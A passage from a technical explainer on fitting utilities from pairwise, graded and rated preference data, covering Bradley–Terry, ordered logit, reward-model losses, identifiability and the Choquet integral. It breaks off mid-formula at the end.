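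In such a case, if every option has its own free utility, the fitted utilities reproduce each option's total wins but not necessarily the result of each pairing. This is because the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to u(a) is the number of comparisons a won minus the number the model predicts it would win, and at the best fit this slope is zero for every option. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which this changes the order. In one version, 100 people compare each pair of three options. A beats B by 55 to 45, A beats C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 73 to 27. The majorities contain no cycle and rank A first. But B has 118 votes in all and A has 110, so the fitted utilities are 0.63 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. More votes on the pair A and B would eventually reverse the ranking, so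 when the model is wrong, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs people saw.

### Unanimous pairs and penalties

Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, describe how to fit either model by least squares, maximum likelihood or Bayesian estimation. The least-squares method converts each pair's vote into a distance (a 7 to 3 vote gives log(7/3), or 0.85) and finds the utilities whose differences are closest to those distances. It fails when a vote is unanimous, because the distance is then infinite.

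Maximum likelihood can give finite estimates despite a unanimous vote on one pair if other pairs limit how far apart the two options can be. It fails when an option wins all its comparisons, because raising that option's utility always raises the likelihood. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared utilities to the loss. With a penalty of half that sum and no other data, one win for E over D gives an estimated difference of about 0.7, and ten wins out of ten give 2.1. The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that utilities are probably near zero. In simulations, Varin and Firth (2024), *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, found that a ridge penalty predicted much better than plain maximum likelihood. They also derived a way to choose the penalty's strength without refitting the model many times.

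The assumption that comparisons are independent is often false, because the same people judge many pairs. Agresti notes that the utility estimates still converge on the right values if the model holds, but the usual standard errors are wrong. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews models that represent the dependence explicitly and describes them as more realistic but numerically difficult.

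### How hard each comparison pushes

Gradient descent adjusts the utilities in small steps. The loss of one comparison is −log σ(d), where d is the winner's utility minus the loser's, and its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). Each step therefore raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model assigned to the opposite verdict.

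| Verdict | Difference d | Probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of two tied options | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| D over C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| E over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| E over A | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A over E | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A pair 4 units apart in the right order gets a push of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a tied pair. Once the model has learned that E is much better than A, further votes for E over A have almost no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned. However, the largest pushes go to pairs whose label contradicts a confident prediction, and some of those labels are mistakes.

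Votes in both directions stop the utilities from drifting apart. If 62% of people prefer D to C and the current difference is 0.5, the average push upwards is 0.62 × 0.38 and the average push downwards is 0.38 × 0.62. These cancel, so the difference stays at 0.5. The proportion of dissenting votes therefore determines how far apart the two utilities end up.

In a model with shared parameters, the chain rule gives the change in the parameters as the push on the utilities multiplied by the gradient of u(w) − u(l) with respect to the parameters. This gradient is small when the network represents the two options almost identically. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model therefore gets a large update from a refusal paired with a harmful answer, whose representations are very different, but a small update from a correct program paired with a copy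 containing one logical error, whose representations are similar, even if the model ranks the two programs wrongly.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two options' final-layer representations, measured relative to a running average of that distance. The weight does not depend on which option won, so if the model is right, the fit still estimates the same utilities. Xie and colleagues trained two small language models as reward models, each on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. In all four cases, NormBT raised the average on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and accuracy on reasoning pairs by 3 to 8 points. Accuracy on easier categories changed little, though in one case it fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on chat pairs.

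### The hinge loss

Some methods do without a probability model. The hinge loss with a margin of 1 is

$$\max\big(0,\;1-(u(w)-u(l))\big).$$

The hinge loss is zero when the winner's utility is at least one unit above the loser's, and otherwise increases linearly the further the winner falls short of that margin. On the true utilities, the loss is zero for "E over D" and "E over A", 0.5 for "D over C" and 5 for a mistaken "A over E". Without the margin, giving every option the same utility would reduce the loss to zero. If the utility function is additive, as in UTADIS, minimising the total hinge loss is again a linear programme.

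The hinge loss handles disagreement differently from the logistic loss. Suppose seven of ten people prefer D to C. As the utility of D minus that of C rises from −1 to 1, each unit lowers the loss on the majority's votes by 7 and raises the loss on the minority's by 3. Beyond 1, the majority's loss stays at zero while the minority's keeps rising, so the best difference is exactly 1. A vote of 98 to 2 gives the same result. For a single pair, the difference fitted with the hinge loss therefore reflects which option the majority prefers but not how large the majority is, whereas Bradley–Terry gives 0.85 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. In a model with many attributes, the distances between options come from fitting all the pairs at once, and partly from any penalty the analyst puts on the weights. The hinge loss is adequate for ranking when people mostly agree, but it is a poor choice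 if the size of the utility differences matters or if someone later needs to know how often people would choose one option over another.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for the answer "equally good". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among its limitations, since it forces a strict preference on every pair. The model of Rao and Kupper (1967) adds one parameter, a threshold ζ. People report a tie when the noisy difference between their impressions lies between −ζ and ζ, so

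$$P(\text{tie})=\sigma(\zeta-d)-\sigma(-\zeta-d).$$

With ζ = 0.5, people comparing D with C prefer D 50% of the time, prefer C 27% and report a tie 23%. For E and A, ties fall to 2%.

Analysts often delete the ties and fit the ordinary model to the remaining votes. Here, 50 votes for D and 27 for C remain, which gives an estimated difference of 0.62 when the true difference is 0.5. The deleted ties were evidence that the options are close. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option gives 0.47, which is much closer to the true value and needs no new software. Neither method distinguishes ties that mean "equal" from ties that mean "I don't know". Afsharrad and colleagues put both meanings in a single middle level.

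### Pairs derived from scores

Anyone who has scores can turn them into pairs. If a rater gave D a 4 and C a 3, D counts as preferred to C. When both scores come from the same rater, this removes the effect of how that rater uses the scale.

These pairs are still not equivalent to direct judgements. Five scores yield ten pairs, and a mistake in one score affects four of them, so treating the pairs as independent will make the fit look more certain than it should. The pairs from one rater also never form a cycle, so they cannot reveal that a single utility might be wrong for that person. Their noise also differs from that of direct judgements. If each score is the utility plus Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, D outscores C 64% of the time, and the derived pairs follow Thurstone's model with the noise of the scores. People who see both answers together might notice a difference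 that their separate scores miss. Converting scores to pairs also discards the size of the gap between the scores.

*A practical guide and software for analysing* (2017) recommends pairwise comparison over direct rating. It argues that comparing pairs is simple enough for non-experts, avoids the calibration of scales, and generally has a lower measurement error. It gives the example of an image-quality study that collected ratings in seven sessions and then needed eight more experiments, re-rating some of the images, to put all the scores on one scale.

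### Which pairs to compare

If people compare A only with B, and compare C, D and E only among themselves, the votes cannot show which group is better, because adding 10 to the utilities of C, D and E leaves every compared difference unchanged. So when each option has its own free utility, the graph with a line between every two compared options must be connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any option to any other.

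The comparison graph must be connected, but some connected designs give much smaller errors than others. Shah and colleagues proved that the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate depends on the graph's spectral gap, which is small when only a few comparisons link large groups of options. For the five answers, with a fixed number of votes and utilities close enough for every vote to be about equally informative, spreading the votes evenly over all ten pairs is best. Comparing everything with a single reference answer gives 1.6 times the total squared error. A chain (A with B, B with C, and so on) gives twice the total squared error of the even design, because the estimated distance from A to E accumulates the errors of four links, making the variance of that distance four times as large.

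The choice of pairs also matters because a vote gives less information when the two utilities are far apart. The information a vote gives about the difference d between two utilities is proportional to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 for tied options and 0.018 for E and A. A vote on E and A therefore gives about 7% as much information as a vote on a tied pair.

In a model based on attributes, options don't need to be directly linked, because they share parameters, but the pairs must vary in the attributes that matter. Zhao makes a similar point about chatbots. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn to recognise refusals and good formatting but not subtle factual errors. If the two answers are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

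### Adding strength to the Bradley–Terry loss

The simplest methods for graded comparisons keep the Bradley–Terry loss and modify it according to the stated strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three versions. With d again the winner's utility minus the loser's, and z the strength, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{margin:}\quad & -\log\sigma\big(d-m(z)\big)\\
\text{scaled:}\quad & -m(z)\,\log\sigma(d)\\
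\text{soft label:}\quad & -p(z)\log\sigma(d)-(1-p(z))\log\sigma(-d).
\end{aligned}$$

Meta's Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 project used the scaled loss with factors of 3, 2 and 1. Typical soft labels are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

The three losses do different things to a pair that somebody has labelled "significantly better", as the resulting pushes show.

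| Loss | Push on a tied pair | Push on a pair 4 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| plain Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| scaled by 3 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| soft label of 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the two options apart until they are well beyond 3 units apart. The scaled loss is the same as counting the vote three times, so it changes which pairs most influence the fit but sets no target for the difference. The soft-label loss sets a target of d = log(p/(1 − p)), where the loss is smallest. This target is 2.9 for a label of 0.95 and 0.6 for a label of 0.65, and the loss pulls the options together when they are further apart than that. A label of 0.95 can also be read as a prediction that if one person calls an answer significantly better, 95% of others will prefer it. An analyst could check this with repeated judgements and replace the guessed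 labels with measured ones.

As usually applied, all three depend on numbers chosen in advance. They also bring little reliable benefit. Xie and colleagues compared the margin and scaled losses with plain Bradley–Terry on one of their datasets. The margin loss lowered the RewardBench average by about a point with both language models. The scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points with one and lowered it by 0.4 with the other.

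### Ordered logit on utility differences

A more systematic approach treats the graded comparison as an ordered class and the difference in utility as its underlying quantity. Statisticians had this model decades before reward models. Agresti derived it from noisy utilities, as above. A person forms an impression of each option, and the label depends on which band the difference between the impressions falls into. With two levels it is the Bradley–Terry model, and with three it is Rao and Kupper's model for ties.

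Agresti's data came from 30 secretaries who compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in 1958. For each pair, they reported a strong, moderate or mild preference for one brand, or no preference, giving seven levels. The fitted thresholds were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so a mild preference covered a band 0.46 units wide and a moderate one a band 1.57 units wide. Equally spaced margins of 1, 2 and 3 would have misrepresented how the secretaries used these words.

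If people judged the five answers with the same thresholds, they would report a strong preference for E over A 83% of the time, for E over D 29%, and for D over C 13%. With plain preferences, they would prefer E over A 98% of the time and E over D 82%, a much smaller difference. Graded labels are most useful when the gap between two answers is so large that nearly everyone agrees which is better.

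Afsharrad and colleagues applied this model to reward models. With a and b now in the order in which the annotator saw them, let d = u(a) − u(b), and number the levels from −3 (b is significantly better) to 3 (a is significantly better). Six thresholds separate the seven levels: ζ₋₃, ζ₋₂, ζ₋₁, ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃. For the levels k = 1, 2 and 3,

$$P(a \text{ better at level } k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d),\qquad \zeta_4=+\infty.$$

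For the top level this equals σ(d − ζ₃), so the loss is the margin loss with a margin ζ₃ learned from the data. The lower levels also have an upper threshold. After a label of "slightly better", the ordered model therefore pulls the two utilities back together if their difference is too large for that label, whereas the margin loss would keep pushing them apart however large the difference already is.

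#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Once every training example lies in the right band, the utilities and thresholds can grow together without limit, as they can with ordered classes for single options. For example, E and C are 2 units apart, and with the secretaries' thresholds, the label "moderate" has a probability of 36% for this pair. Doubling the utilities and thresholds raises it to 60%, and doubling them again raises it to 82%.

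Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of squared thresholds. Keeping the thresholds small also keeps the utilities small, because a utility difference that grows while the thresholds stay fixed soon leaves its band. In their training runs, the thresholds and rewards kept growing with λ = 0, settled early with λ = 1, and settled after a series of jumps with λ = 0.1. Reward predictions were unstable during the jumps, so the researchers excluded models saved then. The size of one unit of utility depends partly on λ, which matters when comparing two models' outputs.

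#### Why the thresholds should be symmetric

Suppose swapping the two answers only reverses people's labels. The probability that a is better by at least level k, when the difference is d, is σ(d − ζₖ). After the swap the difference is −d, and the probability of the mirror-image labels is σ(ζ₋ₖ + d). The two probabilities must be equal for every d, so ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ. This leaves three thresholds to estimate instead of six. Agresti obtained the same result by assuming that the order of presentation has no effect.

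Afsharrad and colleagues also tried free thresholds, reasoning that people may criticise more readily than they praise. This is a weak reason for comparisons, because "a is much better than b" and "b is much worse than a" describe the same judgement. Unequal thresholds can only reflect an effect of position or wording. If the effect is just a preference for the first answer, the intercept from the logistic regression can represent it with one extra parameter.

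### Results with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human comparisons with seven levels. They compared the margin, scaled and soft-label losses with three ordered models: the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, the ordered logit with free thresholds, and the all-threshold loss with free thresholds. They trained each combination once, with a single random seed, and tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

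The symmetric ordered logit had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. With Llama on HelpSteer2, its RewardBench average was 0.843, compared with 0.802 for the margin loss, the best of the three simpler methods in that setting. With Mistral on HelpSteer3, it scored below the margin loss on RM-Bench (0.601 against 0.620) and below the scaled loss on RewardBench (0.749 against 0.756). It trailed by the most with Zephyr on HelpSteer2, where its RewardBench average was 0.768, compared with 0.807 for soft labels.

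Averaged over all twelve results, the symmetric ordered logit scores 0.711, the scaled loss 0.694, the margin loss 0.691 and soft labels 0.668. The two versions of the ordered logit with free thresholds average 0.676 and 0.680. The ordered model therefore beat the scaled and margin losses, which are symmetric by construction, only when it was symmetric too. The symmetric version's lead of about two points is encouraging but not decisive, because each combination was run with only one seed.

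The comparison with plain Bradley–Terry covers one case, Llama trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain model misordered 433 pairs and the symmetric ordered logit misordered 282. In the pairs it misordered, the ordered model scored the worse answer 0.50 units above the better one on average, against 3.83 for the plain model. Its largest error was about 2.5 units, against 20. Part of this difference in error size comes from scale, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered model's utilities in a narrow range and the plain model had no such limit. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical difference between that model's scores. The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so it is stronger evidence than their size.

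The ordered model can also predict the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level for 29.7% and was within one level for 72.5%. On the HelpSteer3 validation data, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether thresholds could be added after training with a simpler loss. They froze the margin, scaled and soft-label models and fitted thresholds to each one's utility differences. The margin model did best on the HelpSteer2 test pairs, with an exact accuracy of 16.1%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among seven levels. Its accuracy within one level was 48.7%.

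However, the researchers fitted these thresholds on the same pairs that had trained the reward models. A network usually separates its training pairs more widely than new ones, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs will be too far apart for the test pairs. This would explain why the margin model was within two levels for 95.7% of the training pairs but only 59.6% of the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on fresh pairs might close some of the gap. The experiment still shows that thresholds fitted afterwards on the training data are a poor substitute for thresholds learned together with the utilities.

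Learned thresholds made the model robust to labels shifted by one level, as a consistently harsh or lenient annotator might shift them. In tests by Afsharrad and colleagues, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label shifted. Replacing labels at random did more damage, though the model still matched the original result with a quarter of the labels replaced and learned something useful with half replaced.

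## What each kind of label leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited labels, several different utility functions may fit them equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether this matters in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The labels are sufficient for an intended use if every change to the utilities that leaves the labels unchanged also leaves the result of that use unchanged.

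### Different utilities, same labels

Noise-free preferences determine only the order of the utilities, so applying any strictly increasing function to the utilities leaves every preference unchanged. For example, replacing u with e^u changes the utilities of answers A to E from 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 4 to 1, 2.7, 7.4, 12.2 and 54.6.

This transformation reverses the earlier choice between always giving D and giving A or E with equal chance. The mean for D rises from 2.5 to about 12.2, while the mean for the equal mix of A and E rises from 2.0 to about 27.8. No number of noise-free comparisons between single answers could determine which choice is right.

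Comparisons between gambles could distinguish the original utilities from the transformed ones. Suppose a person ranks gambles by their average utility, and we ask what chance of getting E, and otherwise A, would be exactly as good as getting D for certain. The answer is 62.5% with the original utilities and 21% with the transformed ones. Skalse and colleagues apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that preferences between gambles determine the utilities except for their zero point and unit.

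In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the majority preferring one option to another determines the gap between their utilities. A 73% majority means a gap of 1, and an 88% majority means a gap of 2. The comparisons leave one additive constant undetermined for each group of options they link. Answers to different chatbot prompts usually form separate groups, although *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt.

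Pairwise preferences don't determine the unit of utility, because the choice probability depends on the utility difference divided by the noise scale, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. Fixing the noise scale sets the unit. Shah and colleagues treat the scale as known, and most software sets it to 1. If a second group of judges had the same utilities but twice the noise, the fit would put D 0.25 above C and E 0.75 above D. Both gaps would be half their true size, but the second would still be three times the first.

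Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances. If people chose the worse answer 10% of the time, no matter how large the gap between the two answers was, their votes would reveal only the order of the answers.

Without noise, ordered classes contain even less information than comparisons. B and C are both "acceptable", and swapping their utilities would leave both labels unchanged. With logistic noise, people label B "dissatisfied" 44% of the time and "satisfied" 22%, while for C the figures are reversed, so we can now tell from the labels that C is better. We can still add the same constant to all the utilities and thresholds without changing the label probabilities.

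Here too, the distances depend on the assumed noise. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* notes that applying the same increasing transformation to the hidden impressions and the thresholds leaves the labels unchanged. The logistic assumption excludes most of these transformations, because uneven stretching would give the noise a different shape or spread for different options.

An analyst can also set the unit by fixing the thresholds. Suppose the noise is normal and the two thresholds of a three-class scale are at 0 and 1. If an option's labels split 16%, 68% and 16%, its utility is 0.5 and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If they split 31%, 38% and 31%, the utility is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1. Three classes therefore let us estimate a separate standard deviation for each option. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* develops this point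 for a more general model. Two classes would not be enough, because one proportion cannot determine both the utility and the standard deviation.

Scores determine both the zero and the unit of utility if we take the rater's scale as the utility scale. If the model gives each rater an offset and a spread to correct for different uses of the scale, these can compensate for any shift or rescaling of the utilities, so the scores no longer determine the zero or the unit.

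The table assumes unlimited labels, comparisons of every pair within a group, and a utility function flexible enough to take any values. In the rows with logistic noise, the noise scale is 1.

| Labels | Changes that leave the fit the same | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences, no noise | any strictly increasing transformation of u | order |
| Preferences between gambles, no noise | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant | order and ratios of distances |
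| Pairwise or graded preferences, logistic noise | adding a constant to each linked group | distances within a group, in units of the noise |
| Ordered classes, no noise | any change that keeps every option in its class | order between classes only |
| Ordered classes, logistic noise | adding one constant to all utilities and thresholds | distances in units of the noise, and position relative to the thresholds |
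| Scores from one rater | none | zero, unit and distances on that rater's scale |
| Scores from several raters, each with an offset and a spread | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant | order and ratios of distances |

### Distances from the form of the model

The first row of the table applies to a utility function that can take any shape. A simpler model excludes many of the transformations. For example, if u is a sum with one term for each attribute, e^u is a product with one factor for each attribute. That product is generally not a sum, so a model that requires a sum excludes it. Conjoint measurement theory gives the conditions under which requiring a sum leaves only the zero and the unit of u undetermined. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set it out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

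The method measures differences in one attribute against a fixed difference in another. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between a €20,000 car with 300 litres of boot space and a €21,500 car with 400 litres. In an additive model, the extra €1,500 then lowers utility by exactly as much as the extra 100 litres raise it. If the 300-litre car were €21,500, the same buyer would pay at most €1,000 more for 400 litres. The steps from €20,000 to €21,500 and from €21,500 to €22,500 are therefore equal in utility, although the buyer has never assigned utilities to the cars. More such questions add more equal steps, and a smaller difference in boot space makes the steps smaller.

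This requires options rich enough that an exact match always exists, and preferences that fit a sum, so that the value of boot space does not depend on the price. With only ten cars, the comparisons give a set of inequalities that a range of utility functions will satisfy.

Additivity also doesn't determine which function to average when evaluating gambles. Two buyers could rank all cars identically while one judges gambles by the average of u and the other by the average of e^u. Conjoint measurement gives both the same additive scale. Using that scale to choose between gambles is a further assumption that only questions about gambles can test.

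Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, points out another ambiguity. In a weighted sum of attribute values, we can double an attribute's weight and halve its value function without changing any option's utility. A claim that price is twice as important as boot space therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the two scales. Timonin criticises a study of hotel reviews on this ground because it treated one to five stars for price, location and other criteria as points on a common, evenly spaced scale, an assumption for which he sees no real evidence. In models where criteria interact, comparisons can sometimes separate weights from value functions.

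If utility is linear in the attributes, noise-free comparisons determine the trade-offs between them. Suppose a buyer will pay €3,000 more for a car with 100 extra litres of boot space, but not €4,000 more. A litre is then worth between €30 and €40 to this buyer, and further comparisons would narrow the range. The weights in the earlier car example, −0.3 for each €1,000 and 0.01 for each litre, put the value at about €33 a litre. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves this value and every noise-free choice unchanged. So we can learn from these comparisons how many euros a litre is worth, but not how much utility €1,000 is worth.

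A neural network's form does not fix the distances between utilities, because a large enough network can represent e^u as easily as u. Those distances can still be inferred from noise in the choices, under a weaker assumption than Bradley–Terry's. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) assumes only that some unknown increasing function converts utility gaps into choice probabilities, and that the function is the same for every pair. Two pairs with equal majorities then have equal utility gaps.

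Among the five answers, B beats A with 73% of the votes and C beats B with the same share, so these two gaps are equal whatever the curve. C beats A with 88% and E beats C with 88%, so these gaps are also equal. If we set A to 0 and B to 1, C must be 2 and E must be 4. D beats C with only 62%, so that gap is less than 1, and E beats D with 82%, so that gap is between 1 and 2. D must therefore lie between 2 and 3, and more answers would locate it more exactly.

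Kallus's proof generalises this reasoning. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Any rescaling must preserve such sums, so an increasing rescaling can only multiply every gap by the same constant. The proof requires at least three possible answers to a prompt and enough variety among the gaps.

The argument fails if the curve varies from pair to pair. If we know only that the better answer gets more than half the votes, the size of the majority no longer measures the gap in utility. Kallus notes that we can then generally determine little more than a linear utility function, and even that only up to scale.

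### When the assumed noise is wrong

Suppose one vote in ten is a random click, and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model. E's majority over A falls from 98% to 93%, and D's over C from 62% to 61%. An analyst who doesn't know about the clicks and converts each majority into a distance will underestimate the gap between E and A by a third (2.6 units instead of 4) and the gap between D and C by a tenth (0.45 instead of 0.5).

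The random clicks don't change the order here, because they affect every pair in the same way and a larger utility gap still produces a larger majority. If every pair gets the same number of votes, better options win more votes in total, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by total wins. If the number of votes or the noise differs between pairs, the order can change too.

Kallus's simulations use a stronger distortion. The true curve is a mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, so people hardly notice small gaps but agree on large ones. At the largest shift, a gap of 1 produces a 56% majority and a gap of 2 produces 94%. Under a logistic model, these majorities would imply gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, making the second gap about eleven times as large as the first instead of twice as large.

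In these simulations, the program learned from 1,000 preference pairs how often to give each of ten possible answers. It had to maximise reward without moving too far from its original behaviour, a compromise that depends on distances. The average reward fell as the distortion grew under direct preference optimisation, a common training method that assumes the logistic curve. The best of Kallus's methods, which estimates the curve from the data, earned the highest reward at every level of distortion. In a small experiment with a language model and simulated preferences, direct preference optimisation again deteriorated, but two of the three alternatives were unstable. Estimating the curve can protect against assuming the wrong one, but it makes training harder.

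Estimated trade-offs between attributes can be more robust to a wrong assumption about the noise than the estimated utilities of individual options. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulates comparisons in which each item has its own merit in addition to measured attributes, with one attribute's coefficient fixed at 1. When the noise was normal but the fitted model assumed logistic noise, the estimated merit of one item was off by more than 0.16 on average, while the attribute coefficients remained unbiased. When the noise was logistic, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit was usually more accurate than the method that did not assume a particular noise distribution.

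If no utility function fits the votes, we can still define a best approximation. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts each pair's choice probabilities into log-odds and finds the scores whose differences come closest to them. It weights every pair equally, so the target scores do not depend on which pairs people compared most often. But the scores average over opponents, so in the earlier example, where A narrowly beats both rivals and B beats C by 73 to 27, B still ranks above A.

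The examples so far use one curve for all pairs, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real comparisons do not all follow the same curve. The size of a majority depends partly on how easy a difference is to see. Nearly everybody will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The two majorities are almost equal, so Bradley–Terry assigns almost equal utility gaps, although the second improvement matters far more.

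Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. A stated payment measures the difference in utility between the two answers in units of money, without assumptions about noise, but it does not determine the zero point. Five annotators valued more than 25,000 pairs and reported that valuing a pair took roughly 6–10% longer than giving a plain preference. On new pairs, a model trained on the payments predicted the stated payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain preferences.

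This result shows that people can give usable information about distances, but part of the improvement may come from the unit, because the first model learned the scale of the payments while the second took its unit from the noise. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That evidence is weak, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic errors in judgments of a given pair and makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary between pairs.

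Ratings have a similar problem, since stretching the hidden scale can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Bond and Lang (2019) conclude in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that, without assumptions about the distribution of happiness, real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions that would rule out such a reversal.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask how much an uneven scale matters in practice. They measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the steps between levels, divided by its largest possible value. A scale with equal steps scores 0, and one with a single nonzero step scores 1. Numbering five levels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would score 0.53. In their experiments, people treated the steps as nearly equal, and extreme departures were rare.

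They then re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which had more than 28,000 coefficients in total. About 60% of the results could change sign if any increasing relabelling of the levels was allowed, but only about 25% could under relabellings as mild as those their experiments suggested. The ratio between the effects of unemployment and income was much less stable than the sign of either effect.

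This is compatible with the robust trade-offs in the simulations of paired comparisons, because those simulations used a truly linear utility function with a wrong noise distribution. In the surveys, an attribute may matter more to unhappy people than to happy ones. Stretching the lower end of the scale then increases that attribute's estimated effect relative to other attributes.

### What different uses require

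**Order** is enough for choosing the best of several known options or ranking them all, so getting the distances right brings no direct benefit for these uses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to select the best of several answers can learn any increasing transformation of the true reward, because it will select the same answer. They therefore suggest that an ordinary classifier could replace the Bradley–Terry model. The classifier learns to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without seeing the competing answer, and its output serves as the score.

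**Distances** matter when a decision involves an average, as in the choice between D and the mixture of A and E. Decisions about a medical treatment with uncertain results also involve averages, as does choosing between two chatbots that each do better on different questions. Skalse and colleagues find that noise-free comparisons are not enough for planning when actions have random outcomes. Comparing averages requires only the ratios of distances, because changing the zero or the unit affects every average in the same way.

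The unit also matters when a decision weighs utility against something outside the utility function, such as money or computing time. When developers train a chatbot, they often subtract from the utility a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. If they fix the penalty's weight, doubling all the utilities halves the penalty's relative importance. If they instead fix how far the behaviour may move, as Kallus does, the unit has no effect on the result.

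Adding up several people's utilities requires a common unit, which separate Bradley–Terry fits do not provide. If Anna answers consistently and Ben often clicks carelessly, Anna's fitted utility gaps will be larger even if both care equally about the answers. Adding their utilities would then give Anna more influence because of her consistency. Standardising each person's utilities removes this effect but assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

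Deciding whether even the best option is good enough requires an **absolute level**. A chatbot, for example, might have to decide whether to show its best draft or admit that it cannot help. Comparisons among the drafts cannot settle this, since subtracting 10 from every utility would leave the fit unchanged. Ordered classes can settle it because they place the drafts relative to a threshold, as with answer E, which lies 1.75 units above the start of "satisfied". Scores can also settle it if the rater has a clear idea of what counts as good enough. So can comparisons that include "give no answer" as an option, because its utility becomes the zero point and any draft with a positive utility is better than giving no answer.

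## One interpretable model trained on each kind of label

The company-car example comes from Bresson and colleagues, who built a neural network called NEUR-HCI and trained it separately on classes, scores and pairs. An analyst can read its parameters as the importance of single criteria and of pairs of criteria, which is rarely possible with a neural network. The network has the same structure for all three kinds of label, and only the loss changes.

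### Why a weighted sum is not always enough

NEUR-HCI computes the utility of an option in two steps:

$$U(x)=A\big(u_1(x_1),\dots,u_n(x_n)\big).$$

Here uᵢ is the **marginal utility** of attribute i, A is the aggregation function, and both give values from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If A is a weighted sum, its weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

A weighted sum cannot represent a preference for balance. Suppose a buyer looks only at price and comfort, and prefers a car with marginal utilities of (0.4, 0.4) to one with (1, 0) and to one with (0, 1). With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the balanced car scores 0.4 and the other two score w₁ and w₂. At least one of those weights is 0.5 or more, so a weighted sum always ranks at least one of the other cars above the balanced one.

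Adding a term for the lower of the two marginal utilities solves the problem. With weights of 0.3 on price, 0.3 on comfort and 0.4 on this minimum, the balanced car gets 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.4. Each of the others gets 0.3, because its minimum is zero.

This argument holds only if the marginal utilities are fixed. If the analyst can change them too, a weighted sum can rank the balanced car first. For example, raising its marginal utility from 0.4 to 0.6 on both criteria puts it ahead by 0.6 to 0.5 under equal weights. But no choice of marginal utilities lets a sum represent a trade-off between two criteria that depends on a third. A buyer might pay €1,000 for extra boot space in a car for five people but not in a car for two. A sum can't represent this preference because it gives the extra space the same value in both cars.

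### The Choquet integral

The sum with a minimum term is a special case of the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. It gives a weight μ(S) to every group S of criteria. The empty group has a weight of 0, the full set has a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. Such a system of weights is a **fuzzy measure**. To compute the integral, sort the marginal utilities from the lowest, a₍₁₎, to the highest, a₍ₙ₎, and set a₍₀₎ = 0. Then

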